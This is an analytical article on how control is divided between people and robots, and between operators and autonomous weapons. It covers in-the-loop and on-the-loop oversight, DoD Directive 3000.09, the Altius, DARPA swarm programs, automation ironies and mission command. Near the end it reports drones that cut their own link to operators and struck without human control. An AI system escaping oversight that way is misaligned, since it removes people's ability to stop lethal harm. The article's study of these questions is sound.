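# Human–robot collaboration and shared control in workplaces and on battlefields

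## How people and machines divide control

In human–robot collaboration, a person and a robot work on the same task or in the same space. Robots in factories, warehouses and armed forces now take many actions that a person used to decide on one by one. Dividing control means deciding which of those actions still need a person and what that person's role is. Even a small detail, such as what happens when the person does nothing, can affect how control is divided.

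Take the Altius, a drone from the American defense company Anduril. It can find a target, track it and attack it without help. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which means that the drone carries the mission through while an operator watches and can step in. In the field it seems to run differently. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has picked out a possible target, the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. (Both accounts appear in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, from Just Security, a site for national-security law.)

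The same drone, with the same sensors, software and operator, can be set either to wait for approval before it strikes or to strike unless the operator stops it. The two settings differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator looks away at the wrong moment, the drone strikes only under the second setting. The crew of a Patriot air-defense battery changes the same default when it switches between that system's two modes.

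### The loop, and the person who supervises it

Engineers call a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a loop, and they have long sorted machines by where the person stands in relation to it. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), reports that a review for NASA split control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without as early as 1965, and traces how the two categories became three. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person watching it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the action once the machine has started. Human Rights Watch published much the same three definitions for weapons in 2012.

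The division of control usually depends on how quickly decisions must be made. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told a Senate committee that some US systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep up with events.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the vocabulary, and his best example is an ordinary car. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep its distance from the car ahead. If the loop is "driving", the driver steers, switches the system on and off, and is plainly in the loop. If the loop is "keeping distance", the same driver in the same seat is merely on it. Military cases slide about in the same way. A fighter pilot who gives a general order to a formation of unmanned aircraft might count as in the loop or on it, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO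 secretary general, would put a person who gives only the initial order out of the loop altogether. DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. (His replacement is meaningful human control, a standard that asks whether people's reasons really shape what the machine does.)

The car example is a good reason to name the action whenever using these terms, but a weaker reason to give them up. Much of the confusion comes from leaving out the action, and "in the loop for the decision to fire" is clear enough.

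In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors a machine that does the moment-to-moment work, stepping in when needed. Part of the idea comes from undersea work in the 1970s, where an operator on the surface might program a manipulator arm to unscrew a nut, watch it turn, and grab the control stick if the nut jammed. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's sequence of five roles for the supervisor: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening to correct it, and learning from the result for next time. Poor planning and instruction make more monitoring and intervention necessary later. The machine may need the supervisor's approval before it acts, or it may act unless the supervisor stops it. In shared control, by contrast, the person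 and robot both steer the same action at the same time.

### Three categories of weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target and does not use the term "in the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

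Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. This match holds for simple cases but becomes less accurate for more complex ones.

The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so its use of "autonomous" does not mean that the human is out of the loop. "Out of the loop" describes only autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. A possible example is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for something to attack) that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly select and hit targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

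The Department of Defense's definition of operator-supervised weapons also requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before the harm is done. The everyday sense of "on the loop" has no such requirement, so it includes an operator who watches a screen and has a stop button but could never press it in time.

Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects a target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a model of tank is too general to qualify. Some "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets they chose. Nobody approves anything after launch, so an operator who selects a formation does not decide which individual tank is hit.

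Just Security describes a case where this matters. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the original human decision covers less and less of what the drones end up doing.

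A weapon may be able to do more than its users let it do. Just Security describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. When the Department of Defense decides which weapons need senior approval, it counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. If the Altius has a mode in which it is meant to act unless stopped, it would therefore count as autonomous even if its crews usually left that mode off.

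These definitions may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new text seems to have become public by early December.

### Awareness, authority and responsibility

People who talk about "keeping a human in control" often conflate three things that different parties can hold: awareness of the situation, authority to override the machine, and responsibility for the result. In the case of the scattered tanks, the drones have the most recent information, from their sensors. The commander who approved the original target is presumably responsible for a bad strike, if anyone is, although Just Security doubts that the law is clear even on this. People can call the drones back only if the radio link still works.

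*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) takes three levels of situational awareness from earlier research: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what comes next. A person supervising drones that inspect a building might see a low-battery warning (perceiving), realize that this drone was covering the north wall (understanding), and expect a gap in the scan unless another drone takes over (anticipating). A supervisor can see accurate readings on a screen without understanding what they mean or anticipating what comes next.

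Xu and colleagues tested six professional pilots on simulated fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots maintained awareness with five to ten drones, but with more than that they switched to reacting to alerts. Their authority over each drone stayed the same, even though they knew less about it. A simulator study of six people can't establish how many drones other pilots could keep track of.

In ordinary workplaces too, the person with authority to override a machine may not be the one who knows its current state. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where one worker watches the automatic controls and calls a more experienced colleague if something looks wrong. The colleague has the power to act but lacks the watcher's recent knowledge of the process, and may also be out of practice. Bainbridge also mentions a plant where managers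 had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

Several people can be responsible for the use of a weapon at the same time. The Department of Defense requires appropriate care from those who authorize its use, those who direct it and those who operate the weapon. In a single strike, these may be three people in three places, and none of them necessarily knows the most about the target at the moment of impact.

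### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The oldest way to divide the work was to ask whether people or machines do each part better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of strengths for each. He thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning deductively. Sheridan, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, calls the list obviously out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people at several of the things Fitts thought people did better. There is still no agreed replacement, perhaps because machines keep improving.

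Even with an up-to-date list, assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, leaves out how they will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated while doing only the leftover tasks. Bainbridge takes this criticism from other writers of the time.

Sheridan and William Verplank took a different approach in 1978. Many people then talked as if a system either was automated or wasn't, and the two engineers answered with a scale of ten levels. Chen and colleagues print a later version, from which these five come:

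| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 5 | Suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The two ways of running the Altius are roughly levels 5 and 6. Critics have faulted the scale for giving designers no guidance on which level to pick. Sheridan replies that the scale was never intended for that purpose in the 1978 paper.

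Bainbridge argued that automation makes the hard parts of an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts, so a higher level of automation doesn't simply mean less work for the person. She criticized designers who regard the operator as unreliable, automate everything they know how to automate, and leave the operator whatever was too hard to automate, which is mostly dealing with things that go wrong.

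Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why people struggle to take over from automatic systems. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and sets it swinging around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. Operators are called to take over when the process is already misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. They also don't know its current state. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

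Watching for the alarm is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. It is also illogical to ask the operator to check the computer's decisions when the company installed the computer because it makes them better than the operator does.

Bainbridge based her argument on studies of process plants and cockpits, not on an experiment of her own. She thought some of the damage could be avoided, for instance by giving operators a period of hands-on control in each shift or practice on a simulator. Later evidence supports at least her point about skill. In a simulated fault-finding task that Chen and colleagues review, people who had worked with the most automated aid did worse when they had to return to manual work. Bainbridge also concluded that the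 systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the standard remedies of her own field (training, procedures, design, more automation) can also add to the problem they were meant to reduce.

### What a single scale hides

A level from one to ten does not show which functions the machine has taken over. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and a colleague separated four: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their own flight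 paths after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. A single number would average these different functions and would not show how far the machine's analysis had shaped the operators' choice.

A level of automation is even harder to assign to a fleet than to a single machine. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, the operator can fly one drone by hand while the others continue automatically, so no single level describes the whole fleet.

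The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the more basic assumption that the person must lose any control the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. Whether they can achieve this is partly an empirical question, and it is more plausible for some machines than for others. An operator with a good display and ten minutes to think may well have both, but one with a few seconds probably has only the automation, even if the console has buttons for intervening.

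People who build, buy and regulate these machines hold, broadly, five views of where control should lie. Those most cautious about machine decisions want a person to approve each action before the machine takes it. Others would let the machine proceed while a supervisor watches and can veto its actions. Some military thinkers want a commander to set limits on targets, area and time in advance, then let the machine act within them. Many engineers of collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people without a fence, prefer to build physical limits on force, speed or distance into the machine, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Those who favor shared control want human and robot commands blended continuously, under a rule, known as arbitration, that sets how much weight each one gets.

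## Approving each action or supervising with a veto

The laws of war require soldiers to tell fighters from civilians, and to weigh the harm an attack may do to civilians against its military advantage. Both judgments depend on context. A man with a rifle may be a sentry, a hunter or a soldier about to surrender, and a bridge that matters a great deal on the day an army has to cross it may matter very little a week later. People who want a human in the loop for every use of force usually start here. Free Press, a small outlet critical of Anduril, gives examples of how a targeting system could pick the wrong victim: an enemy feeds it a false signal, or a civilian vehicle happens to give off emissions that cross a threshold. A person looking at the same scene might catch the mistake. (Or might not, which is what much of the argument is about.)

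### The case for approval

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2012, wants a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and more than 70 countries also want a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and many of them have endorsed all or some of these elements. Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that prevent harm. The Pentagon's 2023 directive instead calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, and Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

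Strictly speaking, the proposed ban would not require human approval before every shot, since autonomous weapons that attack only objects could stay legal under regulation. But for weapons aimed at people, it would leave a person to select the targets, which in practice means a human in the loop.

Many supporters of approval would want a person to decide even if a machine could apply the law flawlessly, because they think a machine can't grasp what it is to take a life. The legal scholar Heller (2023) rejects this argument but reports that some of its defenders believe a decision to kill calls for someone who can suffer for it and risk sacrifice, which no machine can do. Others believe a machine without human understanding or compassion will never be able to follow the law.

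*Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that there should be limits on how far an army turns killing into a system, because systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Requiring approval for each action gives a person the chance to stop the system. A soldier who can't bring himself to fire on a crowd can withhold approval, and the weapon won't fire. He doesn't need to act quickly or have access to a stop button.

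Heller objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers get tired and frightened and misread what they see. In a reply, Bo disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy.

Heller seems at least partly right. If the case for approval rests on people following the law better than machines do, better machines could undermine it. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, warned for a similar reason against basing regulation on the state of the technology at the time. The argument that someone should have to face the decision to kill doesn't depend on accuracy, so progress in AI doesn't weaken it, but that argument also can't show that approval saves lives.

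In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes the case from a soldier's perspective, based on a decision he got wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The platoon had already taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

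Ramos thinks AI could have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them. He still opposes letting a machine decide, because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier works out which from behavior and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He thinks more data and computing power will never remove this limit.

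The story doesn't fit the conclusion well. A person was in the loop, with air support, good communications and elite troops, and all his sources agreed. The episode doesn't show that a machine would have done worse. The claim about permanent limits also resembles earlier predictions that AI has proved wrong, and the child by the road is a hard case for people too. The story does support having a person approve actions with the help of information from a machine. It also shows an advantage of having an approver after a mistake, because Ramos could say straight away whose decision it had been.

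Ramos limits his argument to close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can distinguish targets more easily.

### The case for the veto

Those exceptions include the systems that people have supervised with a veto the longest. Some warships carry guns and missiles that can detect, track and fire on incoming weapons automatically while the crew watches and can call off an engagement. Patriot batteries can do much the same on land. Automatic fire matters because a crew may not have time to approve each shot. A missile that skims the waves at 300 meters per second and comes into radar view 24 kilometers away will arrive in 80 seconds. If eight arrive together, a crew that approves each shot in turn has ten seconds per decision, and less after subtracting the interceptors'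 flight time.

The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch nearly agree about some defensive weapons. The Pentagon's directive does not require senior review for certain weapons that defend a local area from "time-critical or saturation attacks" by shooting at objects, not people. Human Rights Watch concedes that such an exception may be legitimate.

The argument starts when armies want to use the same arrangement elsewhere. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear rules to unambiguous sensor data, from autonomous ones, which have to interpret an unstructured world. A gun that defends a ship against fast objects heading straight for it is much closer to the automated kind, so we can learn little from its record about a drone over a city. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US AI policy group ARI, similarly argues that the urgent issue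 is now the spread of modern AI into a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded systems were used in, rather than autonomy as such.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. Supporters of approving each action see this as a reason to slow targeting down, while supporters of a veto see it as a reason to stop making the machine wait, at least when the enemy sets the pace. A ship's crew under missile attack can't choose the pace, but an army deciding which buildings to strike often can.

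The other main argument for the veto is that it lets one person supervise many machines. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the need for its CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), most military drones needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. DARPA's *CODE* describes an alternative in which one mission commander directs all the aircraft a mission needs. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the agency completed a second phase of flight tests and chose Raytheon to finish the software. The aircraft would find, track, identify and engage targets under established rules of engagement while the commander supervised.

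CODE also relied on approval. The aircraft would recommend coordinated actions, and the supervisor would approve or disapprove them. In an early announcement, DARPA said the supervisor could also send the team to collect more data, which is often the best choice but tends to be overlooked in debates about approval. The supervisor approved actions by a whole team, so one approval could cover decisions that several crews would once have made separately. A person can therefore be in the loop, approving the team's plan, but only on the loop, supervising with a veto, as each aircraft carries it out.

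DARPA went much further with OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program it ran from 2017. It envisioned small infantry units using swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET*). Timothy Chung, who managed the program, told Steinquest that he didn't want "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks" (*Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021). He also thought that methods for controlling one robot, or five, would not work for a hundred.

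A rough calculation supports him. If each of 250 robots needs one decision every ten minutes, and a person takes 30 seconds to consider each one, then every ten minutes of the mission requires 125 minutes of deciding. That would take 13 people doing nothing else.

OFFSET's commanders avoided this by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two trained commanders from one of the program's teams at the final exercise in November 2021. A commander in a virtual-reality headset ordered a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes and swapped places when batteries ran low. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback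 who picks a play and makes small adjustments. She expects this arrangement to matter in civilian work such as parcel delivery, where firms will need one person to be responsible for very large numbers of drones.

Adams and her colleagues estimated the commanders' workload by combining body-sensor readings with a model of visual load. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent counted as overload. Spells of overload were frequent but lasted only a few minutes, and the commanders completed their missions.

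The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can run a large swarm, but poor evidence about vetoes, because nobody had to notice that the swarm was about to kill the wrong person. The enemies and civilians were printed tags, chosen because the robots' cameras could read them easily, and a robot "neutralized" an enemy over a Bluetooth link.

The single commander may also have had other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission but did not directly command the robots. Some of those jobs existed only because the exercise used experimental hardware with short battery lives, so a mature system might need fewer people. Still, "one person for 100 robots" describes who gave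 the orders better than how many people were involved.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the number of robots one person can handle varies with the task, the display and the swarm's behavior. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone flocks and asked them to name the color of the one drone that vanished. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but sudden jumps of eight or more lowered it. The task is artificial, because a real system could flag a missing drone by itself, but the results suggest that a supervisor who copes well with 20 drones may make more mistakes when many more are added at once.

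Supporters of the veto also argue that a supervisor who doesn't have to manage individual robots can watch the whole operation. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), from researchers who took part in OFFSET's field tests, shows how this can work in a search. The operator marks regions of interest on a tablet, and each robot moves to reduce the difference between how the swarm has divided its time among areas and how the operator wants it divided. If one city block carries 60 percent of the priority, the swarm should end up spending about 60 percent of its time there, without anyone steering a robot.

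A display that hides individual robots to spare the supervisor's attention works well for a search, where the supervisor mostly needs to know whether the swarm is covering the right streets. It works less well for a strike, because the decision that needs a veto may concern one robot and one doorway, and the display can hide that decision too.

The scale argument is also weaker than it seems, because most of what a swarm does is flying, looking and changing batteries, and hardly anyone wants a person to approve all of that. If only the strikes need approval, one person may be able to keep up with a big swarm as long as strikes are rare. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes software of this kind, which coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, checks consequential actions against hard limits, and leaves a person to approve those actions and keep an override. Simulated aircraft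 don't face a determined enemy, but the design shows that large numbers are compatible with human approval. The difficulty comes when many strikes are due at once and the person doesn't have time to consider each one.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think they also have the better moral case. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that experienced operators who know the laws of armed conflict could use such weapons to make force more ethical, given suitable control measures, and that banning them would be counterproductive. Although his argument isn't specific to supervision with a veto, it answers the idea that taking the law seriously requires a human to approve each action.

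### One drone, run either way

In practice, very little engineering may separate a system whose operator approves each action from one whose operator supervises with a veto. The clearest example is the Altius, which is sold as "on the loop", meaning supervised with a veto, but is reportedly used with a human approving each strike.

Anduril's Altius drone seems capable of more autonomy. When the company launched the armed versions in 2022, it said the Altius had demonstrated autonomous coordinated strikes and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. A crew can program the drone's mission before takeoff, and Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, described it as having "a brain", in Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024).

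Anduril describes a much more cautious way of using the drone. The company told TWZ, in *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), that a human operator makes the key decisions, including the order to strike once the system has identified a target. After that order, onboard software flies the attack. In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier ran two Altius drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead. The drones searched for signals and found a surface-to-air missile site. The soldier designated the site as hostile and authorized the strike, and the software sent the sensor drone to check the damage.

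Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* reports a demonstration of Anduril's Lattice software in Texas, in which a single engineer controlled four jet drones by voice and keyboard. Before a flight, mission planners using Lattice can require the drones to ask permission before they engage, just as they can set a patrol area or choose formations. In the demonstration, the software asked for authorization to intercept a simulated intruder and again before firing on it, and the engineer approved both times. The magazine notes that Anduril paid the reporters' travel costs and that outsiders could not tell how much of the demonstration the company had programmed beforehand.

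Anduril's own terms don't clearly distinguish the two rules. Jason Levin, a senior engineer there, said in 2026 that the company was working to keep "a human on the loop" so that a person could make the final decisions about which targets to engage (*Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, Aerospace America). But a person who makes the final decision before the aircraft fires is in the loop. Trae Stephens, an Anduril executive, had used the stricter phrase in 2023, when he told the journalist Kara Swisher that "you want a human in the loop on these decisions" (*Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*, reposted by New York News Alert).

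Nearly all of this comes from Anduril, which sells the drone. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, reported a run of bad news for the firm about crashing drones and testing mishaps. The firm's statements are decent evidence of what it wants customers to believe about approval, but weaker evidence of what a crew does under fire.

If the rule is set by procedure, a unit can require approval for each action near a town and switch to a veto when a hundred drones attack its own base. But planners can usually switch off the approval requirement too, and an outsider who inspects the drone can't tell which rule was in force the night before. Just Security describes a dispute of this kind over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya. The manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully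 autonomous because it was used against retreating forces without a data link to the operator. STM disputes this.

### When the person does nothing

If the operator is distracted, confused or dead, a weapon that needs approval for each shot does not fire, while one that fires unless vetoed strikes without review. Which failure is worse depends on the setting.

Suppose an operator fails to answer 100 alarms. At sea, perhaps 99 are real missiles and one is a friendly aircraft. A ship that fires only with approval lets the 99 missiles through, while a ship that fires unless vetoed shoots down the friendly aircraft. In a city, perhaps 80 of the 100 people whom the machine flags are fighters and 20 are civilians. Requiring approval lets the 80 fighters go for the moment, while relying on a veto allows attacks on the 20 civilians. These figures are invented, but the comparison works the same way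 with real ones. If *p* is the share of alarms that are correct, *M* the harm from a missed target and *W* the harm from a wrong strike, relying on a veto does less harm than requiring approval when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different cases in mind. Supporters of the veto tend to picture the ship, where *p* and *M* are both high, while supporters of approval tend to picture the street. Those who object to machines killing at all will reject the formula, because they consider even a correct strike wrong if no person chose it.

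Jamming cuts the operator off for good, so designers have to decide in advance what the machine will do by default. The Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link. DARPA (2019) explained that earlier drones returned to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, whereas CODE aircraft would continue toward the mission's objectives and adapt to new threats together.

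If those aircraft still need approval to strike, they have to hold their fire, so the enemy can disarm them with a jammer. If they may strike unless a supervisor vetoes it, they can still attack, but nobody can stop them, even if the manual gives a human that power. A veto rule therefore needs a second rule for lost links. Requiring the aircraft to hold fire when the link drops would preserve the supervisor's power, but it would leave them as vulnerable to jamming as an approval rule does.

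One reported test shows that the bolder choice can lead to an attack that neither view in this section would allow. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone maker's confirmation that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut around mid-2024 with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. A later article in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the drones cut their own communications link before searching for targets. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

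Approving each action and supervising with a veto also require different kinds of attention. Someone who approves actions can think about something else until a request arrives, but then has to look hard at one target and be willing to say no. If requests come too often, saying yes can become a habit. A supervisor with a veto may get no prompt, so they have to keep watching while the machine does things correctly, notice the one action that is wrong, and stop it before it finishes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events is therefore a much bigger problem for the supervisor.

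A veto system that alerts the supervisor to each planned strike and counts down from 20 seconds works more like an approval system than other veto systems do, because it prompts the supervisor to consider each strike, although the strike still goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. A system that asks for approval 300 times an hour leaves 12 seconds for each request, and its operator may give each one little more thought than they would with only a veto.

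Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, thinks the Pentagon should define what appropriate human judgment means across the whole engagement, rather than fixating on what an operator can do once the weapon is active. On a warship, the captain exercises much of that judgment before any missile appears, when checking who else is flying nearby and deciding whether to switch the defenses to automatic.

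## Setting limits in advance and letting the machine act

A captain who has checked the airspace and switched the ship's defenses to automatic has already made the important decision. Some military thinkers would apply the same reasoning to attacks. They think the commander should exercise control when deploying a weapon, by deciding what kinds of target it may attack, where and for how long, and should answer for that decision. They don't think anyone has to watch what the weapon does afterwards, which is often impossible.

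Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a person has exercised enough judgment if the weapon selects and attacks a target as part of a sequence that follows directly from that person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that flies to a group of armored vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds its own vehicle within seconds. Having a person permit or abort each strike would require 40 operators. Work also worries that a blanket rule requiring live supervision would push commanders back to unguided weapons, which might do more harm to bystanders.

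Jamming is another reason to set a machine's limits in advance. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that they will lose the link within minutes, so the mission depends on what they programmed beforehand. The essay predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but most of the fighting it describes still depends on remote control. Of millions of drones, only thousands can find and strike targets without continuous human control.

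### What the limits do

Deveraux wants planning staffs to work through a checklist before they launch such a weapon. They would set its flight paths, its engagement areas and the longest time it may operate without human contact, then narrow the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and write down why the situation calls for this kind of weapon. A division might hold the authority to launch weapons deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could launch less controversial ones.

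The limits can also specify when a person must approve an action. In an example from *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a commander lets the machines strike enemy armored vehicles moving along a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school.

Each limit reduces the number of things the weapon could mistake for a target. Suppose lookalike vehicles turn up at a rate of *r* per square kilometer per hour, the weapon searches *A* square kilometers for *T* hours, and it misidentifies a fraction *e* of the lookalikes. It will make about *r* × *A* × *T* × *e* mistakes per mission. With one lookalike per 10 square kilometers per hour, an area of 160 square kilometers, half an hour of searching and an error rate of 1 percent, the result is 0.08 mistakes per mission, or one wrong attack in about 12 missions. Doubling both the area and the time raises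 the rate to about one in three missions.

That example is hypothetical except for the search area, which is roughly what LOCAAS could cover. LOCAAS was an American weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in wider or longer searches.

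A tight limit on one thing can make up for a loose limit on another. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, stayed anchored in deep water until it detected a hostile submarine, then released a torpedo. Its operation was not limited to a short period, but there was almost nothing for it to mistake for a target, because its sonar screened out surface ships, no civilian craft operated at that depth, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

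### Mission command, with a machine as the subordinate

Armies already use a method called mission command, in which the commander states the mission's purpose and what subordinates must not do, and the subordinates choose the means. The Prussian army developed it in the nineteenth century, and NATO now uses it as its overall philosophy of command. A captain might receive orders to keep a bridge open until dusk so that a brigade can cross. If the enemy comes by river instead of by road, she moves her guns without asking, because she knows the brigade needs the bridge.

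Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two ways commanders check that subordinates have understood a mission. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and its purpose in their own words, and in a back brief they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Misunderstandings can kill people even when everyone involved is human. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and in the confusion an American A-10 attacked US Marines.

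Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, extend this method to machines. They object that meaningful human control, as they read it, expects a person to supervise and intervene, which jamming and the speed of battle can make impossible. Under meaningful human command, a person keeps authority over the mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to carry it out. (An earlier version of the idea, by Devitt, borrowed from medicine: a commander would write instructions in advance, much as a patient does for doctors.)

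Whether this works depends on how much of mission command a machine can manage. Robert Bunker, a security scholar, rated machines against its principles in 2020. AUSA, the US Army association that published his paper, quotes him as writing that machines don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings:

| Principle | What it requires | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
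|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | The subordinate acts for the stated purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The subordinate works from a required result, not a method | Yes and no | Yes |
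| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | The subordinate weighs risks and acts decisively | Yes | Yes |

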